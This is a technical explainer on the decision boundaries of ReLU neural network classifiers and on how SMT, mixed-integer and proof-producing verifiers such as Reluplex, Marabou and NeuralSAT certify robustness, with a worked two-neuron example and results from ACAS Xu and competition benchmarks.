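# Symbolic reasoning about the decision boundaries of ReLU neural networks, and why it is hard to scale

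## What is the decision boundary of a ReLU network?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and assigns it one class from a fixed set. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. In many networks, the only non-linear operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The decision boundary of such a network consists of finitely many flat pieces, each described exactly by a linear equation and some linear inequalities. Programs that combine logic with linear arithmetic can therefore prove, for example, that no part of the boundary lies within a chosen distance of a particular photograph of a stop sign. Such proofs are often quick for small networks but can require impractical amounts of computation as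 networks grow.

### Networks, patterns and regions

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input, a vector x of d numbers, through a sequence of layers. Starting from h⁽⁰⁾ = x, hidden layer k computes z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, where the weights W⁽ᵏ⁾ and biases b⁽ᵏ⁾ come from training, and then applies ReLU to every entry, so that h⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾). The output layer does the same without the ReLU. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. We write n for the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer and ℓ for the number of layers, counting the output layer. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single affine map, which has the form Vx + a.

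A neuron is active at x if its input z is above zero, and inactive otherwise. The activation pattern of x is the list of these states for all hidden neurons, and a linear region is the set of inputs that share one pattern. The name is apt because, within a region, every ReLU does one fixed thing: it copies its input or it outputs zero. One can then replace the ReLUs of layer k by a diagonal matrix D⁽ᵏ⁾ with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. With two hidden layers this gives

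f(x) = W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾(W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾) + b⁽³⁾,

which multiplies out to Vx + a for some fixed V and a.

The region is a convex polyhedron defined by one linear inequality per hidden neuron. A neuron in the first hidden layer is active where a certain affine function of x is positive, so its state amounts to a linear inequality in x. Once the first layer's states are fixed, the input of a second-layer neuron is an affine function of x too, so its state also amounts to a linear inequality in x, and the same is true in every later layer. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write out the inequalities and the affine map, and observe that a single forward pass is enough to compute them for the region around a given input.

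A network can compute the same function under different activation patterns. For example, *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes a layer whose neurons are all inactive for some inputs. The output for those inputs is the same constant across several adjacent regions, regardless of which earlier neurons are active. Counting patterns can therefore overstate how complicated a network is.

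### From regions to the boundary

A classifier with one output f assigns one class where f is positive and the other where f is negative, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where f = 0. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) point out in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* that multiplying f by a non-zero constant leaves the boundary unchanged.

A network with several classes outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Networks often convert the scores to probabilities with softmax, but softmax preserves their order, so *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes the boundary using only differences of raw scores. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set where fᵢ − fⱼ = 0. A third class may outscore both on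 part of that set, and crossing the set there does not change the prediction. The decision boundary is therefore the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie. A classifier with a single output f is the two-class case with scores f and 0.

Inside one linear region, f equals v·x + a. If v is not zero, the equation v·x + a = 0 defines a hyperplane, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. The part of the hyperplane that satisfies the region's inequalities, if there is any, is a piece of the decision boundary. Many hyperplanes lie entirely outside their own regions, and those regions contribute no boundary piece.

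Because f is continuous, a piece of the boundary that reaches the edge of its region normally continues on the other side at a different angle. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) builds on an observation by Carlini and colleagues that the boundary bends exactly where one neuron changes state. An attacker who sees only a network's labels can find the boundary and use its bends to locate neurons, as steps towards copying the network's weights.

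### A worked example

One example is the network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) − 1/2, with both inputs between 0 and 1. It has d = 2 inputs, one hidden layer of n = 2 neurons, and ℓ = 2 layers. Two neurons allow at most four activation patterns.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Where it holds | f there | Boundary piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 − 1/2 | segment from (1/2, 0) to (1, 1/2) |
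| inactive | active | x2 > x1 | x2 − x1 − 1/2 | segment from (0, 1/2) to (1/2, 1) |
| inactive | inactive | x1 = x2 | −1/2 | none |
| active | active | nowhere | – | none |

The two neurons cannot both be active, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. Both are inactive only on the diagonal x1 = x2, which has no area. That leaves two linear regions with positive area, the triangles on either side of the diagonal. The equation f = 0 is x1 − x2 = 1/2 in the lower triangle and x2 − x1 = 1/2 in the upper one. The boundary consists of these two segments, which don't meet because they are parallel to the diagonal and on opposite sides of it. The class f > 0 occupies two corners of the square, and the class f < 0 occupies the band between them.

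Two neurons in the plane usually produce more activation patterns than this. The toy network in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) produces all four because the lines on which its two neurons switch cross, whereas here they coincide. Since f = |x1 − x2| − 1/2 and |t| = 2·ReLU(t) − t, one ReLU neuron and one linear neuron would be enough to compute f. *DeepShare* (2025) proves that a planar classifier built from a single ReLU neuron and any number of linear ones has either no boundary or one that is a single straight line, two parallel lines, or a line with one bend.

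This small example contains a difficulty that recurs at scale. Each neuron can be active somewhere in the square and inactive elsewhere, but the two are never active together, and one can learn this only by considering them jointly. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds deliberately hard test problems from such opposed pairs of neurons, whose inputs are w·x + b and −w·x + b′. Most tools that work by approximation begin by treating neurons as independent, so they miss the coupling until they do heavier computation.

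Without the constant −1/2, f would be |x1 − x2|, which is zero on the diagonal and positive everywhere else. Defining the boundary as the set f = 0 would then make the diagonal a boundary, even though f is positive on both sides of it. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) avoids this by assigning every input to exactly one class and taking the topological boundary of each class. Under that definition, whether the diagonal is a boundary depends on which class gets the inputs where f = 0. Such cases are rare in trained networks, so the two definitions nearly always agree.

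### Four ways to characterise a boundary

"Characterising the boundary" can mean four quite different tasks, and their costs differ a good deal.

The least demanding task is deciding whether the boundary enters a given set. In the box of inputs within 0.05 of the point (0.6, 0.3) in each coordinate, x1 − x2 ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. It never reaches 1/2, so the boundary doesn't enter the box. If the 0.05 is increased to 0.15, the range becomes 0 to 0.6 and the boundary enters. For a general network, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) writes the task as a formula with one clause per region, joined by "or". Each clause is the condition that x lies in that region and in the given set, and that v·x + a = 0. The formula has a solution exactly when the boundary enters the set, which can be checked with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether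 a logical formula over a theory such as linear arithmetic has a solution.

A more precise task is to measure the distance from a given point to the boundary. From (0.6, 0.3), the nearest boundary point is (0.7, 0.2), at a straight-line distance of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. Measured by the largest change to any single coordinate, as in most work on image classifiers, the distance is 0.1. A method that answers the yes-or-no question for a box can also narrow down this distance by testing boxes of different sizes.

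Listing every piece is more ambitious, because it concerns the whole input space. The example has two pieces, but a trained network can have hundreds even in two dimensions. Piwek and colleagues trained ReLU classifiers on a two-dimensional problem with 300 training points per class, and counted 491 pieces after ordinary training and 254 after adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed inputs to the training data. Test accuracy was slightly higher with adversarial training (100 per cent against 99.65). As they acknowledge, the count ignores how long the pieces are, so it is a rough measure of complexity.

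The remaining task is to enclose the region of one class, called the preimage of that class. In the example, the exact preimage of the positive class is two triangles, each of area 1/8. Often it is enough to find one simpler shape inside the preimage and another that contains it. For the lower triangle, the square with x1 from 3/4 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 1/4 lies inside and has area 1/16, while the square with x1 from 1/2 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 1/2 contains the triangle and has area 1/4. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes such inner and outer approximations as unions of polyhedra. It approximates because computing the exact preimage is infeasible for large networks, as it requires splitting the input space into linear regions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The approximations also bound the proportion of inputs that receive a given class, which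 a single yes-or-no answer about a small box does not do.

### Adversarial examples

Most of the work on these tasks grew out of concern about adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from a correctly classified input but receive a different class. Geometrically, the two inputs are close together but on opposite sides of the decision boundary. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the standard examples. In one, light vandalism makes a car's vision system miss a stop sign. In the other, an attacker searches for a small change to a malicious program that leads a detector to classify it as safe.

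The flatness of the pieces helps explain why short steps can cross the boundary. Within one linear region the score has a constant gradient, so the shortest route to f = 0 runs along the gradient and has length |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this to show that a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example near x whenever the score at x is small or the gradient is large, provided the region extends far enough to contain the step. The true class must also stay the same, or the new answer would not be a mistake. At (0.6, 0.3) the score is −0.2 and the gradient has length √2, so the distance is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14, as found above.

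Troxell and colleagues define robustness using the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A network is robust at an input x if the margin stays above zero for every input within a chosen distance ε of x. Because the scores vary continuously, this means that the network classifies x correctly and the decision boundary does not enter the surrounding ball. Checking robustness is therefore an instance of the deciding task, and by far the most studied one. The general form is a verification query, which is the problem of determining whether any input in a given set makes the network produce a given kind of output.

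### Why testing cannot prove absence

Testing inputs can settle such a query only by finding a misclassified one, which is a counterexample that anyone can check. If every tested input is classified correctly, the query remains open, because a ball contains infinitely many inputs and testing covers only finitely many. For example, in the box of inputs within 0.11 of (0.6, 0.3) in each coordinate, the boundary cuts off one corner, and the other class occupies about 0.4 per cent of the box. A hundred points drawn at random would all miss that corner about two times in three.

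Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how misleading sampling can be in a related problem, finding circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. They tested four image-recognition settings. Circuits checked only on sampled inputs agreed with the network throughout the surrounding continuous neighbourhood in 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Proving agreement over the neighbourhood guaranteed 100 per cent, but raised the average time from under a second to between 3 and 50 minutes.

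An attack is a more targeted kind of test. Projected gradient descent, the usual choice, moves an input step by step in the direction that most lowers the correct class's score. It would find the clipped corner in the example immediately, but it can also fail completely. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain planted inputs while resisting attack everywhere else. They kept 206 planted counterexamples that neither projected gradient descent, with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, nor AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, could find. In the two networks where they measured it, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 beyond the boundary, inside boxes that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction. Because these networks were built to hide such points, the results don't show how often ordinary training hides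 them. They do show that a failed attack, however thorough, doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples.

### Sound and complete methods

Two words describe what a method must offer in place of testing. A method is sound if it never certifies a false property: when it reports that the boundary stays out of a set, the boundary does stay out. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time. Soundness alone is cheap, since a program that always reports "unknown" has it. The approximate methods that scale best are typically sound and incomplete, while exact methods are both and pay for it in running time. (Albarghouthi also applies the words to the translation of a network into a formula. There, sound means that the formula misses no behaviour of the network, and complete that it adds none.)

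A false proof is much worse than no answer, and the scoring in the field's annual competition reflects this. In the 2026 round, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong result (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

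A verifier can give wrong results because of bugs in its code, even if its method is sound. Zhou and colleagues tested established verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou each certified some non-robust networks as robust. They traced the errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a shared software library that mishandled one type of averaging layer without reporting an error. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

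The proofs usually concern an ideal network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network rounds at every step, so very close to the boundary it can return a different class from the ideal one. The 2026 competition accepted a counterexample as fully valid only if it met the specification exactly when run in one fixed software environment. If the outputs missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a rival that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and concede that whether a counterexample is valid still depends on the software that runs the network.

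## How does an SMT solver answer a question about the boundary?

An SMT solver works on formulas, so the first step is to write the network, the set of inputs and the condition on the output as one formula. If the solver finds a solution, the solution gives an input in the set that meets the output condition. If it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists. The formula usually describes a violation, such as "some point in this box receives another class", so "unsatisfiable" normally means that the network has the desired property.

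### The query as a formula

Each hidden neuron contributes two variables, its input z and its output h. For the worked example, the question whether f can reach 0.6 anywhere on the unit square becomes six lines, all of which must hold:

- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1
- (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1) or (z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)
- (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2) or (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)
- f = h1 + h2 − 1/2
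- f ≥ 0.6

The layers become linear equations, and the input set and output condition become linear inequalities. Only the ReLUs need an "or", one for each neuron. When z = 0, both alternatives hold, but this causes no problem because both give h = 0. In a deeper network, the outputs h of one layer appear in the equations for the inputs z of the next. The formula's size grows only linearly with the number of weights. With several classes, "class j scores at least as high as class i" is also a linear inequality, fⱼ − fᵢ ≥ 0.

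### DPLL(T) and simplex

Solving a set of linear equations and inequalities that must all hold at once is routine. The disjunctions make the formula hard to solve, and most SMT solvers handle them with a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the underlying search for purely Boolean formulas in the early 1960s. The T stands for "theory", which here means linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

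An SMT solver divides the work between a SAT solver and a theory solver. The SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables and has one for each neuron, meaning "this neuron is active". The theory solver handles the linear constraints that correspond to the current values of those variables.

1. The SAT solver picks an undecided neuron and assumes a state for it. This is a case split, because the solver must consider the opposite state later unless it finds a solution first.
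2. It draws the Boolean consequences. A clause is a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold, so if all but one are already false, the last must be true.
3. The theory solver checks whether the linear constraints for the states assumed so far have a common solution.
4. If they have none, the SAT solver records the clash as a new clause, which rules out that combination of states for good, and returns to an earlier decision.
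5. The search ends with "satisfiable" when every neuron has a state and the constraints have a solution. It ends with "unsatisfiable" when a clash remains and there is no decision left to undo.

The theory solver in step 3 usually runs the simplex method, which keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. Its equations, known as the tableau, express some variables (the basic ones) in terms of the rest (the non-basic ones). In an update, simplex changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. The equations therefore always hold, but a basic variable may lie outside its bounds. When one does, simplex looks in its equation for a non-basic variable that can move in the direction needed without leaving its own bounds. It swaps the roles of the two variables (a pivot), then updates the one that was out of bounds to a permitted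 value. Simplex repeats this until every variable is within its bounds, in which case the current values are a solution, or until no suitable non-basic variable exists, in which case the constraints contradict each other.

On the query f ≥ 0.6, a plain run of this scheme has to refute all four activation patterns. Suppose the SAT solver first assumes that neuron 1 is active. The theory solver finds no contradiction, because neuron 2 is still undecided and nothing limits its output h2. A contradiction appears only once neuron 2 has a state too. If neuron 2 is inactive, f = x1 − x2 − 1/2, which is at most 1/2. If it is active, then x1 = x2 and f = −1/2. The same happens with neuron 1 inactive. Each clause that the solver learns involves both neurons, so it removes only one pattern.

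A network with N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ patterns, and in the worst case the plain encoding makes the solver call simplex for every one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that this worst case also occurs in practice, so the plain encoding is useful only for very small networks. The networks they wanted to check had 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns.

Earlier methods ran into the same obstacle or avoided it by accepting some limitation. Pulina and Tacchella (2010, 2012) replaced smooth activation functions with piecewise-linear approximations and passed the result to existing SMT solvers, refining the approximation whenever a counterexample was spurious. Their method handled networks of at most 20 hidden neurons. Huang and colleagues (2016) replaced the continuous neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points, which they checked layer by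 layer. Their method is not tied to a particular activation function, but Katz and colleagues object that a negative answer then holds only if the finite set represents the neighbourhood faithfully. Bastani and colleagues (2016) searched only a neighbourhood so small that no ReLU changes state in it, which reduces the problem to a single linear program (a set of linear constraints, with or without a linear quantity to optimise).

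### What bounds can settle beforehand

A solver can avoid many case splits by first computing the range of each neuron's input. For example, the points of the unit square within 0.2 of (0.9, 0.1) in each coordinate have x1 between 0.7 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.3. Hence z1 is between 0.4 and 1, and z2 is between −1 and −0.4. Neuron 1 is therefore active and neuron 2 inactive at all of these points, so the solver can drop both disjunctions.

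At the centre f is 0.3, so the query is whether f can be zero or less somewhere in the box. One linear program answers this by minimising x1 − x2 − 1/2. The minimum is −0.1 at the corner (0.7, 0.3), which is past the boundary. The straight line from the centre to that corner crosses the boundary at (0.75, 0.25).

The bounds help less on the whole square. Both z1 and z2 range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable, meaning that the bounds allow each to be active for some inputs and inactive for others. Each output h is at most 1, so the bounds give only f ≤ 3/2, which doesn't exclude 0.6, and the solver has to split. If neuron 1 is active, then z2 = −z1 is at most zero, so h2 = 0 and f ≤ 1/2. If neuron 1 is inactive, then h1 = 0, and since h2 ≤ 1, again f ≤ 1/2. Both cases exclude 0.6, so the answer is no. The solver still had to split on neuron 1, but the bounds reduced four cases to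 two, because each case led to a contradiction before the solver had to split on neuron 2.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built their method on the idea that a solver should postpone such splits and can often avoid them. They added the ReLU to the theory as a primitive constraint alongside the linear ones, so the formula contains no "or" whose cases the SAT solver must enumerate. They then extended simplex to handle the new constraint and called the result Reluplex.

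Ordinary simplex lets a variable temporarily violate its bounds. Reluplex also lets a pair (z, h) temporarily violate h = max(0, z). To repair the pair, it either sets h to max(0, z) or, if h is not negative, sets z equal to h. If the variable that must change is basic, Reluplex first pivots to make it non-basic. A repair can push other variables out of bounds or break other pairs, and Reluplex then repairs those.

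The method performs at its best on the query "can f reach 0 on the unit square?" The condition f ≥ 0 requires h1 + h2 to be at least 1/2. The solver starts with all variables at zero.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h1 + h2 is below 1/2 |
| Raise h1 to 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | h1 differs from max(0, z1) |
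| Raise z1 to 1/2, and x1 with it | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | none |

After two pivots and two updates, the search ends at (1/2, 0), an endpoint of one of the two boundary pieces. It reaches this point without fixing any neuron as active or inactive.

For f ≥ 0.6, where no solution exists, the repairs repeat in a cycle. The sum h1 + h2 must be at least 1.1, and since neither output can exceed 1, simplex may return h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.1. Repairing neuron 1 sets z1 to 1, which makes z2 equal to −1, so h2 should be 0. Lowering h2 to 0 forces h1 up to 1.1, above its bound, and correcting that brings h2 back to 0.1. To guarantee that the search ends, Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches a threshold, which Katz and colleagues set at 5 after some experiments. Here a single split leads to the two contradictions found above.

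Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. The first is bound tightening. Each equation in the tableau limits its basic variable, which can't exceed the sum of the largest possible values of the terms on the other side. From z2 = −z1 and z1 ≥ 0, for example, Reluplex derives z2 ≤ 0. If the new bounds show that a neuron's input can't be negative or can't be positive, Reluplex can fix the neuron's state without a split. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest.

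The second technique is conflict analysis. Suppose Reluplex has made eight nested splits and derives a lower bound for some variable that exceeds its upper bound. If the contradiction depends on split 5 but on no later split, the search can undo splits 6, 7 and 8 immediately instead of trying their opposite cases.

Katz and colleagues prove that the rules are sound and complete. The rules are complete because the solver can always split on every ReLU first, which leaves an ordinary simplex problem in each case. Their program, however, uses floating-point arithmetic, because exact fractions are at least ten times slower and a query can need millions of pivots. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds the tableau if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

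### The ACAS Xu experiment

The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers had trained 45 networks, together under 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the intruding aircraft, and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in all. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

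Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on two of the networks, using eight simple, satisfiable queries with a four-hour limit on each. Among the SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 answered none, while Yices and MathSAT answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within about a second each and timed out on every query that required case splits. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. The SMT solvers lacked a ReLU primitive and also used exact arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't show how much Reluplex's new treatment of ReLUs contributed by itself.

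They then checked ten properties of the system, each on between 1 and 45 networks. Five of them show the range of outcomes:

| Property | Outcome | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 | 1,522,384 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
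| If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 network | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| With large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | refuted for 1 network | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | timed out for 1 network | – | – |

The solver refuted one property by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, a discrepancy that simulations had also revealed. The last property was so hard partly because it covers almost the entire input space. Across all ten properties, the solver nested at most 69 splits, far fewer than the 300 that a full enumeration would need.

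The time also depended heavily on the size of the input set. On one network, Katz and colleagues tested whether the advice stays constant in a box around each of five points. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when the box extended 0.01 in each direction, 221 seconds at 0.025, and about four hours at 0.1. With a larger box, bounds settle fewer neurons in advance and leave more of them unstable.

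These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified. They are small by current standards, and the ACAS Xu properties are now a routine benchmark.

### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, written by some of the same researchers, and has since replaced most of the original method. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes.

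The default configuration replaces the repair loop with a procedure called DeepSoI, which adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce that total. It searches over a relaxation of the network, a simpler set of constraints that allows every true behaviour and possibly some false ones. If the total reaches zero, the values satisfy the real network, so the query is satisfiable. Because DeepSoI works on the sum, it is less prone than Reluplex to repeatedly repairing one neuron's constraint by breaking another's, as in the example above. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex. They also use the total to decide which neuron to split next, choosing the one with the largest estimated effect on it.

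Case splits also take less computation now. Marabou introduces for each neuron an extra variable a = h − z, which is never negative. The active case is then a ≤ 0 and the inactive case is h ≤ 0, so a split only changes a bound, without adding an equation or recomputing the tableau. By the developers' own measurement, this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

Marabou's largest change of approach is that it no longer relies on the tableau alone for its bounds. At every new state of the search, it also passes bounds through the network layer by layer, using the split decisions made so far, and gives the solver any tighter bounds it finds. For networks with at most ten inputs, it can also divide the input box among several processors, which suits ACAS Xu with its five inputs but not images with hundreds. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, whose own verifier comes next, found that the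 2021 version of Marabou was excellent on ACAS Xu, where it proved 138 of 139 true properties, but reported errors on all the larger image networks they tried.

### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

Reluplex moved the ReLU disjunctions out of the SAT solver. This avoided enumerating combinations of neuron states, but it also gave up much of what makes SAT solvers fast, according to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023). The paper's verifier, NeuralSAT, returns to one Boolean variable per neuron. The enumeration remains manageable because NeuralSAT's theory solver is much stronger than plain simplex. After each decision, it computes bounds for the whole network and fixes the state of any neuron whose bounds no longer straddle zero, without a split.

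The main hoped-for gain comes from learned clauses. Suppose the solver's third decision is to assume that neuron 5 is inactive, and its sixth is to assume that neuron 1 is active. Suppose existing clauses then force neurons 2, 4 and 3 to be active in turn, but another clause forbids neurons 3 and 4 from both being active. The solver traces the conflict backwards, finds that the two assumptions were enough to cause it, and learns the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". It can then return straight to the third decision, skipping the fourth and fifth, and conclude there that neuron 1 is inactive. The clause remains valid everywhere else in the search.

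NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 search nodes or 50 seconds. It discards all its decisions, keeps the learned clauses, and begins again with a different order of neurons. A poor early choice then wastes less time, and the new search can skip what the previous one ruled out.

Duong and colleagues measured the effect of restarts on 60 hard robustness problems for image classifiers, after removing every problem that two leading tools could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 58 of the 60 with restarts and 38 without them, with a limit of half an hour per problem. Restarts also reduced the median number of decisions by 9 per cent. This is good evidence for restarts combined with clause learning, but the researchers never switched clause learning off, so the experiment doesn't show what learning contributes alone. The strongest competitor, α,β-CROWN, solved all 60 without learning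 clauses.

Their argument that clause learning becomes more valuable as networks grow is weaker. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses had 16 entries on average, and they point out that each such clause can exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ activation patterns. But a 16-entry clause excludes the same share of patterns in a network of any size, one in 2¹⁶, or about one in 65,000. The value of learning depends on whether the search would otherwise have visited the excluded patterns, and only a test without learning could establish that.

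A solver can also reuse learned clauses in later queries. If two neuron states are incompatible for every input in a box, they are incompatible in any smaller box inside it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses this to pass clauses from one query to a later, narrower one. At each step of the new search, a SAT solver checks the current neuron states against the inherited clauses and either prunes the branch or fixes further neurons. Narrowing down the distance to the boundary with a series of boxes involves many such related queries.

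### The mixed-integer encoding

The main alternative to an SMT solver is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must take whole-number values. Each neuron has an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1 and records whether the neuron is active. If l and u are a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's input z, the ReLU becomes four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

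With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. With a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. In each case, the remaining upper limit on h excludes no value that h can take. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, gives the encoding in this form. The version that Katz and colleagues gave to Gurobi in 2017 used one very large constant M for every neuron, in place of −l and u. Constraints of this type are called "big-M" after that constant.

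A mixed-integer solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, whose solution gives an upper limit on the true answer. If that limit doesn't settle the query, the solver sets one a to 0 and then to 1, the same case split as before, and solves the linear program again for each value. The number of splits it needs depends on the constants.

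In the running example, suppose that −l = u = M for both neurons, where M is at least 1 so that the constraints are valid. When a can be a fraction, the two upper limits on h allow at most (z + M)/2. Since z1 and z2 add up to zero, h1 + h2 can reach M, and the relaxed maximum of f is M − 1/2. With the tightest valid constant, M = 1, this maximum is 1/2, so the solver rules out f ≥ 0.6 without splitting. With M = 1,000, it is 999.5, which is too loose to rule out f ≥ 0.6, so the solver has to branch. The linear program accounts for z1 and z2 being opposites, which adding up interval bounds did not, but this helps only if the constants are tight.

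Good bounds therefore matter as much here as they do in an SMT solver, and the two families now overlap. Marabou has an optional mode that computes bounds first and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues added it because Gurobi and their own solver tend to solve different queries. Ladner and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, also uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. The constants in that formulation come from α,β-CROWN's own bound computation.

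### Proofs that another program can check

When a solver answers "satisfiable", we can check its solution by running the network on it. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such evidence, and bugs and rounding can make it wrong, as the planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues showed. Since 2022, several groups have made verifiers output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

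*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the first method for producing proofs in Marabou. The proof is a tree that mirrors the search. Each branching is a case split, and each leaf needs evidence that its linear constraints contradict each other. By Farkas' lemma, a classical result, this evidence can always be a list of multipliers with which the constraints add up to an obvious falsehood. In the running example, the leaf where neuron 1 is active has h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 0, which add up to h1 + h2 ≤ 1, but the query requires a sum of at least 1.1. The leaf where neuron 1 is inactive has h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 1, which give the same contradiction. The bound h2 ≤ 0 in the first leaf depends on a ReLU and does not follow from linear equations alone, so the proof must include a separate short lemma for it.

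Checking each leaf is simple arithmetic, but a proof tree can have exponentially many leaves. This probably can't be avoided in general, because polynomial-size proofs for all unsatisfiable queries would imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Existing proofs do contain much unnecessary material, however. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) traced which lemmas each contradiction used and deleted the rest. Their best method shortened proofs by 37 to 82 per cent on average, depending on the benchmark, but made verification 7 to 20 per cent slower.

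The same analysis yields learned clauses. If a contradiction used only some of the case splits above it, those splits alone are incompatible, and the solver can record this as a clause. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle by connecting Marabou to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so that an independent checker, Carcara, can verify them in exact arithmetic. Earlier tools learned clauses less directly. For example, Ehlers's Planet, which appeared in the same year as Reluplex, repeatedly called a linear-programming solver to find which neuron states caused a contradiction.

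Isac and colleagues ran PICID and two other tools on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 90 minutes each:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved | Proofs that passed checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with Alethe proofs | 40 | 82 | 82 |
| PICID, without parallel search | 42 | 95 | 94 |
| PICID, on 16 cores | 45 | 110 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | 58 |

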